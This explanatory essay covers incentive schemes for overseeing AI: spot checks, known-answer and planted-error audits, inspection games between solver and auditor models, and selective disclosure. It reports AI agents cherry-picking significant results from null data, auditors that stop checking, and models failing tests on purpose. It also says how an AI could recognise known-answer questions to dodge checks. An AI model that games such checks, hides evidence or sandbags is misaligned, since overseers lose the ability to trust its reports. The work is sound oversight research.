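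Missing false claims weakens deterrence just as checking less often does. If the overseer checks one claim in ten but recognises a false one only half the time, the chance of catching a lie is 0.05 and the penalty must be at least 19g. Reviewers who skip their checks have the same effect. Checks that wrongly reject true claims penalise honest work. If the overseer sets the smallest penalty that deters lying and 5% of checks on true claims wrongly reject them, an honest AI loses 0.05g per claim on average. The average loss is the same at any q, but rarer checks concentrate it in fewer and larger penalties.

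### Auditing reports above a cut-off

An AI that reports a quantity can gain more from a big exaggeration than from a small one, so it makes sense to check high reports more often. The linear mechanism does this for noisy checks. Meir and colleagues also designed a more economical scheme for checks that reveal the quantity exactly. For example, if an AI writes programs and reports what share of a fixed set of tests each one passes, the overseer can find the exact share by rerunning the tests.

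The scheme has a cut-off γ and a penalty cap ξ, so no payment can be below −ξ:

- The overseer never checks a report of γ or less, and pays γ for it.
- She checks a higher report r with probability (r − γ)/(r + ξ). She pays r if she doesn't check it or if the check confirms it.
- If the check contradicts the report, she pays −ξ.

With γ at 0.6 and no penalties, she checks a report of 0.9 with probability 0.3/0.9, or one in three. With penalties capped at 1, the probability falls to 0.3/1.9, or about 16%.

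The formula gives every false report above the cut-off an average reward of exactly γ. Without penalties, a false report of 0.9 earns 0.9 two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.6. With penalties capped at 1, it averages 0.842 × 0.9 − 0.158 × 1, which is also 0.6. The AI could get 0.6 without risk by making a low report. This is the deterrence condition again, with r − γ as the gain and γ + ξ as the loss.

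The overseer needs fewer checks because it gives poor programs more reward than they deserve. Suppose the AI writes 100 programs, of which 40 pass 95% of their tests, 40 pass 70% and 20 pass 50%. The table shows the average number of checks when the AI is honest.

| Cut-off γ | Average overpayment per program | Checks with ξ = 0 | Checks with ξ = 1 | Checks with ξ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 42.6 | 7.8 |
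| 0.5 | 0 | 30.4 | 13.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 20.5 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 10.5 | 5.1 | 1.0 |

A cut-off of 0.5 causes no overpayment here because none of the programs is worse than that, but the overseer would have to know this in advance.

Meir and colleagues consider schemes in which honesty is always a best policy, an honest report never earns less than the true quantity, and no payment falls below −ξ. They prove that for any such scheme, some cut-off scheme needs no more checks and overpays no more, however the true quantities are distributed.

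The proof defines γ as the most a liar can expect under the other scheme once the overseer punishes every lie she catches with the maximum penalty, ξ. Honest agents must expect at least γ, or they would lie, so the other scheme overpays at least as much as the cut-off scheme with that γ. An unchecked report of r must earn at least r, because it might be honest. If the overseer checks reports of r with probability q, a false one is therefore worth at least (1 − q)r − qξ. This can't exceed γ, so q must be at least (r − γ)/(r + ξ), which is the cut-off scheme's check probability.

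When the cap on penalties is zero, which economists call *limited liability*, the overseer can withhold a reward but can't take anything away. If some programs might pass no tests, she has to check every report above zero to avoid overpaying. An AI with such a program earns nothing by reporting honestly and can't be penalized for lying, so it gains from lying if there is any chance its report won't be checked.

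Tolerating a little excess credit can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. Using the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, Meir and colleagues calculate that a teacher could keep the average excess below 5% of the grade, without using penalties, by retesting only 20% of students. This works well because few SAT scores are very low. If scores were spread evenly from zero to the maximum, the teacher would need to retest about 32% to achieve the same result.

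The tax example treats the share of income a person keeps as the grade. The top American tax rate in 2013 was about 40%, so a cut-off of 0.6 overpays nobody, but it requires auditing 30% of the population. Raising the cut-off to 0.75, which caps the tax rate at 25%, reduces the share audited to 14.6%, with an average overpayment of 0.003. In both cases, the only penalty is that people caught cheating lose all their income.

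A teacher who doesn't know the distribution can set each student's cut-off using the other students' reports, so no student can affect her own cut-off. This adds at most 1/n to the average overpayment for n students. But if one AI makes all the reports, it can use some of them to influence the cut-off for others.

Honest reporting is also only tied for best under this scheme. A program that passes half its tests earns 0.6 on average whether the AI reports 0.5 or falsely reports 0.9. Checking high reports slightly more often than the formula requires makes this exaggeration earn less than honesty, but the AI still has no reason to distinguish among reports below the cut-off.

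### Known-answer questions and the option to skip

An overseer who can't impose penalties can still rely on checking only a few claims, provided the unchecked ones earn nothing by themselves. Companies that pay people online to label images often do this by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. Workers can't tell which questions these are, so any answer might affect their pay.

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule for such tasks. The worker may skip any question, and the payment depends only on the known-answer questions. It starts at a fixed amount, and each correct answer multiplies it by 1/T, each skip leaves it unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero. With T at one half and three known-answer questions, a payment that starts at 10 cents doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents.

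The rule makes T the threshold for answering. If a worker has confidence p in her answer to one of the known-answer questions, answering multiplies her expected payment by

p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T,

while skipping multiplies it by 1. She therefore gains by answering exactly when p exceeds T. Because she doesn't know which questions count, she does best by applying this threshold to all of them.

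In the running example, suppose the overseer hides ten known-answer questions among the 100 and sets T at 0.75. The AI's expected payment is about 2.7 times the starting amount if it answers only the 40 questions where its confidence is 0.95, about 2.1 times if it answers 80, and 1.1 times if it answers all 100. Even under the best of these policies, answering only the 40, the AI has about an 18% chance of getting a hidden question wrong and earning nothing.

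Adding up points would produce the same threshold with less risk. For the 80-cent task, the overseer could pay a third of the maximum for each correct answer and half that amount for each skip. But someone who skips every question or guesses at random between two options would then earn 40 cents on average, compared with only 10 cents under the multiplying rule.

Shah and Zhou prove that theirs is the only rule that gives workers a strict incentive to follow the threshold and pays the minimum when every attempted known-answer question is wrong. At confidence T, a worker must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

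T × (payment if right) + (1 − T) × (payment if wrong) = payment if skipped.

Suppose a worker gets one question wrong and skips the rest, so she earns the minimum payment of zero. Now suppose she answers one of the skipped questions. The right side of the equation is zero and payments can't be negative, so both payments on the left must be zero. Repeating this step shows that one wrong answer must reduce the payment to zero, however many others are right.

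Shah and Zhou tried the rule in nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 35 workers for each task and payment method. Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted than workers who received a fixed amount per correct answer, at a similar total cost. Majority votes among several workers also usually had fewer errors under the rule, often half as many or less. Shah and Zhou call these results preliminary, because people who see a payment rule for a few minutes may not work out the best response to it.

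The derivation assumes that a worker's errors on different questions are independent, which may not hold for an AI. Suppose the threshold T is one half, both questions in a task have known answers, and the AI's answers to both rest on the same assumption, which has a 45% chance of being right. The rule is meant to make the AI skip both questions, because 0.45 is below the threshold. But answering both quadruples the payment 45% of the time, so the expected payment is 1.8 times the starting amount, which is more than the AI would get by skipping.

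Known-answer questions also have to resemble the others. An AI that recognises them, perhaps because it saw them in training, can answer them carefully and guess on the rest. Recognition is hard to prevent when the overseer wants the AI to answer questions that are too difficult for her, because the questions she already knows the answers to will tend to be easier.

### Spot checks in peer grading

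When trusted answers are scarce, comparing several people's reports seems like an easy substitute, which economists call *peer prediction*. In a large class, for example, students might grade each other's essays and earn points for agreeing with other graders, while a teaching assistant checks a few of the grades.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that adding peer comparison can increase the number of checks needed. Students grading essays can agree without reading them if they all grade by something easy to see, such as length or formatting. Their reports alone don't show whether they agree about quality or about length.

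Suppose the effort of reading an essay carefully is as bad for a student as losing 0.1 points. Careful graders agree with the teaching assistant, and with each other, 80% of the time. Grades based on length agree with any careful grade only half the time, but always agree with each other. If the assistant checks a student, the student earns 1 point for agreeing with the assistant and nothing for disagreeing.

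If unchecked students receive a fixed number of points, a student who reads carefully gains 0.3 points if checked and nothing otherwise. Careful reading is worthwhile if the probability of a check is at least 0.1/0.3, or one in three, whatever the other students do.

Unchecked students might instead earn a point for agreeing with a classmate. If everyone else grades by length, a student who reads carefully then loses half a point on average whenever there is no check. The check probability must be at least 75% to make careful reading worthwhile. The teacher could settle for making students better off when the whole class grades carefully than when it grades by length, but that still requires 60%.

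Gao and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. The flat payment requires no more checks than any peer-prediction scheme they knew of that works without advance knowledge of how reports are distributed, though for some of these schemes the result needs a further technical condition. The flat payment also gives a stronger guarantee, because careful grading is best for each student even if the others are lazy.

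Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reply that the comparison depends on its assumptions. The comparison fixes the reward for a checked grade, but multiplying that reward by ten would cut the required check probability from one in three to one in thirty. It adds up payments over separate essays, whereas a tournament that pays graders by rank can motivate effort for less money. It also assumes that lazy students agree perfectly.

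In their simulations of tournaments at a fairly high level of effort, two agreement-based measures motivated graders better than checking 60% of the work did. But the simulated graders always reported honestly what they saw, and their errors were independent. Xu and colleagues accept that graders' shared reliance on superficial cues, such as how authoritative a language model's answer sounds, remains a potentially strong objection to peer prediction. The objection may be stronger still when an overseer compares copies of the same AI, since the copies are likely to notice the same cues and make the same mistakes.

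Teachers can also make fewer checks by letting how often they check depend on the grade a student reports. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) studies peer grading of assignments that are either good or bad. A student earns a reward only if a teaching assistant checks the grade she reports and agrees with it, so students want to be checked. They are tempted to report the more common grade without reading the assignment.

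In the paper's example, 80% of assignments are good, and students and assistants each recognise the true quality 90% of the time. The reward is 25 times the cost of reading. A teacher who checks every report with the same probability has to check half of them. Under the best scheme, the teacher checks about 10% of "good" reports and 29% of "bad" ones.

These probabilities are inversely proportional to how often honest students report each grade, which is 74% for "good" and 26% for "bad". Always reporting "good" therefore earns the same as always reporting "bad", about 1.88 times the cost of reading. Honest grading also earns this amount after subtracting that cost. At these rates, students are indifferent between honest grading and always reporting the same grade, and checking slightly more often makes honesty strictly better.

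With three students grading each assignment, the assistant has to grade only 18% of the assignments, compared with 50% under a fixed check probability. With ten students, the share rises to 23%, because it is more likely that at least one of them will report "bad".

To limit the assistant's total work, the teacher must sometimes ignore the result of a check the assistant has already done. If one student reports "good" and another reports "bad", she may have the assistant grade the assignment to check the second student but not use the result to reward the first. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that using every result for all the students who graded the assignment would increase the assistant's total work, because it would reward "good" reports too often and the teacher would need more checks elsewhere to deter lazy grading.

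## When the checker also responds to incentives

Even the best scheme for random checks fails if the overseer doesn't carry them out. When a scheme works, the AI is honest, so each check takes the overseer's time without catching a lie. She then has a reason to skip checks, and if she skips enough of them, the AI again has an incentive to lie.

### The inspection game

Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. An inspector who can't check everything decides whether to inspect someone who gains by breaking a rule. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) lists arms control, tax audits and fare evasion among the applications.

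*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to two language models trained together. A *solver* answers questions, and an *auditor* decides which answers to check. The solver receives a reward R unless an audit finds its answer dishonest, in which case it receives a lower reward P. A dishonest answer also brings an extra reward Ω, the temptation, whether or not the auditor catches it. This extra reward may arise, for example, because human raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to an admission of ignorance. If the auditor checks with probability q, dishonesty adds Ω to the solver's reward and subtracts q(R − P) on average.

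The auditor gains B for catching a dishonest answer, loses f for auditing an honest one, and loses another c on every audit. If a share h of the answers is honest, an audit is worth (1 − h)B − hf − c on average.

Neither model can settle on always doing the same thing. If the solver is always honest, the auditor does best by never auditing, and the solver then gains by cheating. If the solver always cheats, the auditor does best by auditing everything, and the solver then gains by being honest. (This assumes that the temptation is smaller than R − P and that catching a dishonest answer is worth more than an audit costs.) In the only equilibrium, both act at random, each with the probability that leaves the other indifferent:

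q = Ω/(R − P) and h = (B − c)/(B + f).

Suppose R = 1, P = −1, Ω = 0.5, B = 1, c = 0.1 and f = 0.2. The auditor then checks 0.5/2 = 25% of the answers, and the solver is honest 0.9/1.2 = 75% of the time.

If the overseer makes the punishment harsher by lowering P to −4, auditing falls to 0.5/5 = 10%, but honesty stays at 75% because it depends only on the auditor's payoffs. So the share of answers that are both dishonest and unaudited rises from about 19% to 22.5%. To increase honesty, the overseer has to change the auditor's rewards. Doubling B to 2 raises honesty to 86%, but reaching 99% requires a B of 29.8, because the auditor would then find only one dishonest answer in every hundred it checked.

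George Tsebelis described this "paradox of penalties" in 1989 and 1990. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that partly support it. People inspected less when punishments were higher, but offenders responded to punishments more than the equilibrium predicts, so harsher punishment may still help in practice.

Two models in training may also never settle at the equilibrium. Each is indifferent between its options there, so nothing pulls them back after a small change. Training can then cycle, with auditing falling as honesty rises, and returning once dishonesty spreads.

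### Committing to checks in advance

An overseer who does her own auditing faces the same problem. Suppose she loses 1 if she misses a dishonest answer, 0.1 for each check, and another 0.2 if the answer she checks is honest, because the check delays good work. These losses give her the same incentives as the auditor above. If she decides separately for each answer whether to check it, she checks 25% of the answers and the solver is honest 75% of the time.

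If she commits to checking 25% of the answers, or very slightly more, whatever she expects to find, the solver gains nothing by cheating and is always honest. Von Stengel proves that this holds for inspection games of this kind, building on work by Michael Maschler from 1966. The inspector checks as often as before but does better, while the other side's payoff stays the same. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership because the inspector announces her strategy and commits to it.

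| Punishment P | Overseer | Answers checked | Honest answers | Overseer's average loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Decides afresh | 25% | 75% | 0.25 |
| −1 | Committed | 25% | 100% | 0.075 |
| −4 | Decides afresh | 10% | 75% | 0.25 |
| −4 | Committed | 10% | 100% | 0.03 |

A harsher punishment reduces the overseer's loss only if she has committed to how often she checks. Becker's argument that a society can punish more harshly and spend less on detection therefore assumes that the society sets the chance of detection in advance and keeps to it.

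Commitment is less effective if the AI can see when the checks have run out. Von Stengel studies an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections and makes them openly. Suppose she has one inspection for ten periods, the penalty for a violation equals the gain from one, and catching a violation ends the game. She inspects with probability 1/11 in the first period, 1/10 in the second if she hasn't yet inspected, and so on. The inspected party obeys until the inspection and then breaks the rule in every remaining period, for an average of 45/11 (about 4.1) violations. Spot checks avoid this problem because the AI has already committed to its claims.

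People can't always commit to monitoring, because they can't always be available to check every decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) therefore has the AI choose whether to act or ask for oversight at the same time as the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. An overseer can leave the checks to a program or delegate them to someone she pays separately, though Agarwal and colleagues note that this person may collude with whoever they are checking. According to *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), even computing the best commitment is hard with as few as two different agents.

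Commitment also reduces flexibility. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) considers enforcement that can repair harm as well as deter it. An enforcer who commits first influences how many people break the rules, while one who waits can respond to the violations that occur.

### Contracts that make checking worthwhile

An overseer who pays for the AI's work can design the payments so that checking costs her nothing. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who buys text or code from an AI provider that can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. The customer sees a rough measure of quality, such as the length of an answer, and can pay for a closer inspection.

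A customer who can commit to random inspections has no best contract, because she can always halve the chance of an inspection and double the payments that follow one. This leaves the provider's incentives unchanged and halves her inspection costs. If she keeps doing this, she ends up promising enormous payments that she almost never makes.

A customer who can't commit will inspect at random only if inspecting and not inspecting cost her the same. So the payment without an inspection must equal the average payment after one plus the cost of inspecting. Suppose she pays 1 without an inspection, 0.9 if an inspection finds good work and 0 if it finds bad work, and an inspection costs 0.1. Even if she expects good work every time, she loses nothing by inspecting. If she inspects a quarter of the time, delivering bad work loses the provider 0.225 on average, so the provider doesn't profit from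 cheating if it saves less than that.

Saig and colleagues prove that commitment is still strictly cheaper whenever the best contract without it pays for inspections. The payment scheme also depends on the customer keeping the money she doesn't pay. A developer saves nothing by giving a model a lower training reward, so the scheme gives her no reason to check a model in training.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

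Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach on programming problems, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, as both solver and auditor. The solver either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then either abstained or wrote one test that a correct program would pass and the solver's program would fail. A separate set of tests determined whether the program was correct.

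Because fixed rewards may not keep both models behaving well, the researchers changed the rewards during training. After each of 80 rounds, they scored the pair on problems outside the training set. A correct program that the auditor left alone scored 1, a wrong program that it caught 0.5, an abstention by the solver 0.1, a false alarm −0.3, and a missed wrong program −1. An algorithm then chose one of eight reward tables for the next round, favouring those that had recently led to high scores while still trying the others.

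The researchers counted wrong programs as hallucinations. On held-out problems, the hallucination rate fell from 61.9% of all responses to 28.6%. The best baseline, a pair trained with a single fixed reward table, ended at 59.8%. A pair trained with simple right-or-wrong rewards ended at 60.8%, and a solver trained alone ended at 62.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Much of the improvement came from abstaining. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the adaptive method had a hallucination rate of 56.75%, compared with 84% for the pair trained on right-or-wrong rewards. But it solved fewer problems than that pair and scored lower than the original model on the researchers' own scale. The abstentions were still well chosen. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer every held-out problem, it failed 86% of those it would have declined, compared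 with 58% of all problems.

Partway through training, the auditor in the pair with the fixed reward table abstained 99.7% of the time. The table gave the solver 0.1 for abstaining and the same for a wrong program that the auditor didn't catch, so once auditing stopped, guessing could not earn the solver less than abstaining.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lapse to correct programs becoming common, as the inspection game predicts. This may not be the whole explanation, because the solver was still wrong about 60% of the time on held-out problems. The auditor also lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for abstaining, so an auditor that was bad at writing tests could have learned to abstain even when errors were common.

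Training the solver alone could also make it abstain on almost every problem. The solver-only baseline gave no reward for abstaining, but in a separate run that gave a reward of 0.1, the solver abstained on 97.5% of held-out problems and all 400 LiveCodeBench problems. The reward was 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, so the solver should have attempted any problem it had more than a 10% chance of solving. Its abstention was probably a training collapse of the kind Che and colleagues describe, rather than the best response to the rewards.

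Agarwal and colleagues also suggest a way to check the auditor. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, and both models can lose points for a missed error. If the judge is always right and reviews 10% of unflagged answers, honesty is the better strategy even if the auditor flags nothing, as long as R − P is more than ten times the temptation.

### A checker that follows fixed rules

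*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* describes an experiment by Bańka and Chudziak in which fixed rules governed the audits. A trader agent proposed a trade, and a risk manager agent approved or rejected it. Both used GPT-4.1. The trader included a short explanation with up to four checkable claims, which covered its intent, whether the risk was within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes was within bounds, and its confidence. The risk manager audited proposals with a set probability and checked a set number of randomly chosen claims. It rejected borderline proposals without checkable claims unless the reported figures were comfortably within the limits.

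When the trader submitted claims, the risk manager approved at least 96% of borderline proposals. Without claims, it approved about 9% when it never audited and none when it always audited. The borderline proposals all obeyed the limits, so rejecting them was always a mistake. The table gives the results with claims when the risk manager audited 30% of proposals.

| Claims checked per audit | Borderline proposals approved | Approvals that broke the limits | Audits that found a problem |
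|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 98% | 1.2% | 22% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.0% | 26% |

Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the threat of random checks was enough to keep the trader honest, but their results only weakly support this. In the standard version, the trader gained 1 if the risk manager approved a bad proposal and lost 2 if an audit exposed it. Even if audits always exposed bad proposals, the trader's average gain from an approved bad proposal would still have been positive, at 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. Bad approvals were also below 1% when there were no audits. The approval rules and GPT-4.1's own tendencies may therefore explain the low rate better than the audits do.

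The zero in the table is also puzzling. If 26% of full audits find at least one bad claim among four, checking one claim at random should find a problem in at least 6.5% of audits.

In another version, the trader gained 2 from a bad approval and lost only 1 if caught. Bad approvals stayed at 0.4%, and the share of audits that found a problem didn't rise. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that a trader with this incentive may make narrower or more cautious claims to avoid inconsistencies an audit could detect. If so, a low failure rate may mean only that the trader has given the auditor less to check.

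The rules also kept the risk manager auditing. On borderline proposals, the two agents' combined payoff was 1.64 with no audits and 1.54 with constant audits. If auditing had reduced the risk manager's own payoff and it could have chosen each time whether to audit, it might have stopped.

The experiment used one model and a stylised, one-off trade, and its audits always had access to the truth. The rules already rejected silence in borderline cases, so the results don't show whether agents would learn to demand checkable claims on their own.

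### Paying people to check reliable AI

Human reviewers also have less reason to check carefully as an AI's errors become rarer, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A company may respond by delaying a better AI, dropping human review, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers engaged, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

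*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) works out how fast a reviewer's pay must rise as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability ε, and a reviewer who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability e. The effort is as bad for her as losing e²/2 in pay. If she earns W for each correct answer she submits, her effort raises her expected pay by εWe, because it matters only when the AI is wrong. Her best effort is therefore εW. To get an effort of 0.5, her employer must set W at 5 when the AI's error rate is 10%, 50 when it is 1%, and 500 when it is 0.1%.

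Paying only for randomly checked answers doesn't lower the employer's average payment. If she checks a tenth of the answers, she must pay ten times as much for each correct answer she checks. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay is proportional to accuracy, it must grow at least as fast as 1/ε. More complicated rules based on accuracy, including ones that reward agreement with other reviewers, still require pay to grow without limit as ε approaches zero.

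An employer could instead pay for the checking itself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who use AI and adds a reward that covers a fifth of the cost of verification. More workers in the model then find it worthwhile to verify the AI's output, and fewer let quality fall. But the employer must be able to observe the verification to reward it, and a reviewer may open every file without reading it carefully.

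Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. In a small share of tasks, the employer replaces the AI's answer with one she knows is wrong and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting it. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, the reviewer's best effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however reliable the AI is. The bonuses cost 0.25 per task on average, while paying for accuracy would cost about 50 if the AI were wrong 1% of the time.

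In simulations using survey and protein data, the full method, which also chooses which items to send to reviewers, cut the budget needed for a given level of precision by roughly 70–80%. The simulations assumed that reviewers respond to pay exactly as the model predicts.

Planted errors could also keep the auditor in the inspection game checking answers. When the solver is always honest, no finite B makes auditing worthwhile unless some errors are planted. If 5% of the answers the auditor sees contain planted errors, a B of 5.8 is enough. Agarwal and colleagues cite a similar result by David Rahman, who showed in 2012 that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest.

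Like known-answer questions, planted errors work only if the reviewer can't tell them from the real thing.

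## Selective disclosure: choosing which evidence to show

Random checks and planted errors help an overseer catch false statements, but an AI can also mislead her with true statements if it leaves others out. Suppose an agent runs 20 experiments on a treatment that has no effect. Each has a 5% chance of producing a result that is significant at the 5% level, a common standard in the sciences for taking an effect seriously. The chance that at least one of the 20 meets this standard is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one does, the agent reports it and doesn't mention the other 19. If the overseer reruns the analysis on the same data, she will confirm every number in the report.

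She may still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose she thinks at first that the treatment has a 50% chance of working, and that an experiment would detect a working treatment 80% of the time. One significant result from a single experiment should raise her estimate to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or 94%. If she knows that the agent ran 20 experiments, it should raise her estimate to only 61%, because a useless treatment would produce at least one significant result 64% of the time. If she saw that only one of the 20 results was significant, she would be almost certain that the treatment doesn't work, since a working one would have produced about 16.

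### Why hiding evidence should fail

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument, now known as *unravelling*, that hiding evidence should fail. Suppose an AI has written a program that passes 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a set of tests, with equal probability. The AI knows the result and can show it or say nothing. The overseer gives the AI a reward equal to the share of tests she expects the program to pass.

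If the AI always stayed silent, she would pay 0.5, so an AI whose program passes 75% or 100% would do better by showing its result. But then silence would mean that the program passes 0%, 25% or 50%, and she would pay only 0.25 for it. An AI at 50% would now show its result too, which would lower the payment for silence to 0.125, so an AI at 25% would do the same. Only an AI whose program fails every test has no reason to show its result, so she can infer from silence that the program fails them all.

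The argument assumes that the overseer knows the AI has the evidence and that the AI can't fake it. Showing the evidence must have no downside for the AI apart from its effect on her opinion. If the AI withholds it, she must assume it is as unfavorable as possible, and the AI must expect her to do so. The AI must also always want her to think better of its work.

The 20 experiments violate the premise about what the overseer knows, because she sees only one and doesn't know that there were 20. If she knew, she could treat each missing experiment as a failure, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding any. Although the agent can prove that an experiment took place, it can't easily prove that no others did.

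### When the AI may have nothing to show

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how unravelling stops when the sender may have no evidence. Suppose the share of tests a program passes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With probability n, the AI has no test results, and it can't prove that it has none. An AI with bad results can then stay silent and look the same as one that never ran the tests.

The AI shows any result above some cut-off x and hides the rest. At the cut-off it must be indifferent, so x must equal the average quality of the silent programs:

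x = [n·½ + (1 − n)·x·(x/2)]/[n + (1 − n)·x].

The solution is x = √n/(1 + √n). If the AI lacks results a quarter of the time, it hides any result below one third. If it lacks them only 1% of the time, it still hides any result below 0.09, so a small doubt about whether evidence exists lets the AI hide a much larger amount of bad news.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a loss from disclosure has a similar effect. If the AI always has results but loses 0.1 by showing them, perhaps because they reveal a trade secret, it hides any result below 0.2. The hidden results average 0.1, so staying silent gives the AI 0.1, the same as it would keep after showing a result of 0.2.

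In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld a number, and that senders took advantage of this by withholding low numbers.

An overseer who controls the reward could make it a rule to pay nothing for silence. Every AI with results would then show them, but an AI without results would also get nothing, although its program is worth 0.5 on average. Suppose the overseer wants payments to match what programs are worth, and her loss is the squared error. When n is a quarter, paying nothing for silence gives an average loss of 0.0625. Paying one third, which is the average worth of silent programs in Dye's equilibrium, reduces the loss to 0.016, the lowest that any payment for silence can achieve, even though she sees less evidence.

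Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry proved a general version of this result in 2017. They compared an overseer who commits to a payment policy in advance with one who sees the evidence and then pays what she thinks is right. Both reach the same outcome if the AI wants the highest payment whatever evidence it has, and the overseer loses more the further a payment is from the right one. The AI must also show all its evidence when it has nothing to gain by hiding any.

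Commitment mattered in the inspection game because checking an honest AI took effort, so the overseer was tempted to stop. Here, reading whatever the AI shows her takes no effort, so she doesn't need to commit. If reading the evidence takes a week, she again needs a way to commit to doing it.

### Checking one part of a case

Sometimes the overseer knows that all the evidence exists but has time to look at only part of it. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied this problem in 2004, using the example of a job candidate who tells an employer about two previous jobs. The employer wants to hire anyone whose average performance was good enough, but has time to call only one of the previous employers.

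Suppose performance in each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and the employer wants to hire if the two add up to at least 1. If she calls one of them at random and hires when she hears 0.5 or more, she makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. She can do better by letting the candidate choose whom she calls, as long as she raises the bar. With a bar of t, at least one half, her chance of a mistake is

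(1 − t)² + ½(2t − 1)².

The first term is the chance of hiring someone with one good job and one very bad one, and the second is the chance of rejecting someone who was fairly good at both. The sum is lowest at t = 2/3, where it is one sixth. With the bar at t = 0.5, letting the candidate choose is no better than calling at random.

No other rule lowers the chance of a mistake below one sixth, even with longer conversations or random choices. Suppose one candidate scores 0.6 in both jobs and should be hired, while two others should be rejected because each scores 0.6 in a different job and 0.1 in the other. If she hires the good candidate after hearing one score of 0.6, one of the other two can get hired by reporting the same score in the same job. She must make at least one mistake among the three. Glazer and Rubinstein use this constraint to turn the search for the best rule into a linear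 programming problem.

The employer doesn't need to commit to the bar of two thirds, because she would want to reject candidates below it anyway. If candidates direct her to their better job and she hears a score of v, the other score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to v. The chance that the two scores add up to at least 1 is (2v − 1)/v, which is one half at v = 2/3 and falls as v gets smaller.

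The AI's choice of what to show is useful here because the overseer knows there are exactly two jobs and sets the required score accordingly. If a candidate had held 20 jobs and mentioned only the best two, a score of two thirds would mean little.

### Tests an AI can fail on purpose

The last premise of unravelling, that the AI wants to look good, can also be false. A model might want to appear less capable than it is, for instance if its developer adds restrictions to models that do well on a hacking test. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, study tests that any agent can fail on purpose. The overseer asks the agent for a claim, chooses a pass-or-fail test based on it, and sees the result but not whether the agent tried.

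In the simplest example, one type of agent can always pass the test and another never can. The overseer can reserve a prize for the able type by giving it to whoever passes. But she can't reserve it for the unable type, because the able type would fail deliberately. Similarly, a developer can't use a failed test alone to show that a model lacks an ability.

An agent can also fail a test by refusing to hand over a document, so the model covers hidden evidence too. In this example, if the overseer could see that the agent skipped the test, or could get the result without its cooperation, she could give the prize only to whichever type she chose. This is a reason to collect records automatically instead of asking the AI for them.

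Ball and Kattwinkel also work out which test to use when several are available. Suppose agents who truthfully claim a skill pass test A 90% of the time and everyone else passes it 30% of the time, while the figures for test B are 80% and 40%. The overseer could use A and randomly turn one pass in nine into a failure. Truthful agents would then pass 80% of the time, as they do on B, but others would pass only about 27% of the time. For agents who make this claim, she can therefore achieve anything with A that she could with B. The best test may differ for another claim, so she should choose the test after hearing the claim.

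### What AI research agents leave out

AI agents that analyse data can do in an hour what the 20-experiment example describes. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme that had 2,000 participants and no effect on any of the nine outcomes measured. They let agents choose the outcome, the follow-up date and which participants to include, and asked them for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

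The individual analyses were sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's analysis code on new data, only 4–6% of the results were significant, about what chance would produce. But GPT-6-Luna chose which results to report, and when the programme had no effect, it still reported a significant result 98% of the time. An agent would have to report the best of about 76 independent tests to reach that rate. When the programme did have an effect, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result every time. Its report is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and a reader who thinks the programme has a 50% chance of working should raise that estimate to only 50.5%.

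Except for GPT-6-Luna, the agents nearly always included a correction for the number of tests somewhere in the report. But the opening of the report gave the corrected figure for only 7–25% of the significant findings, depending on the agent, and the agents never used it in the single finding they returned.

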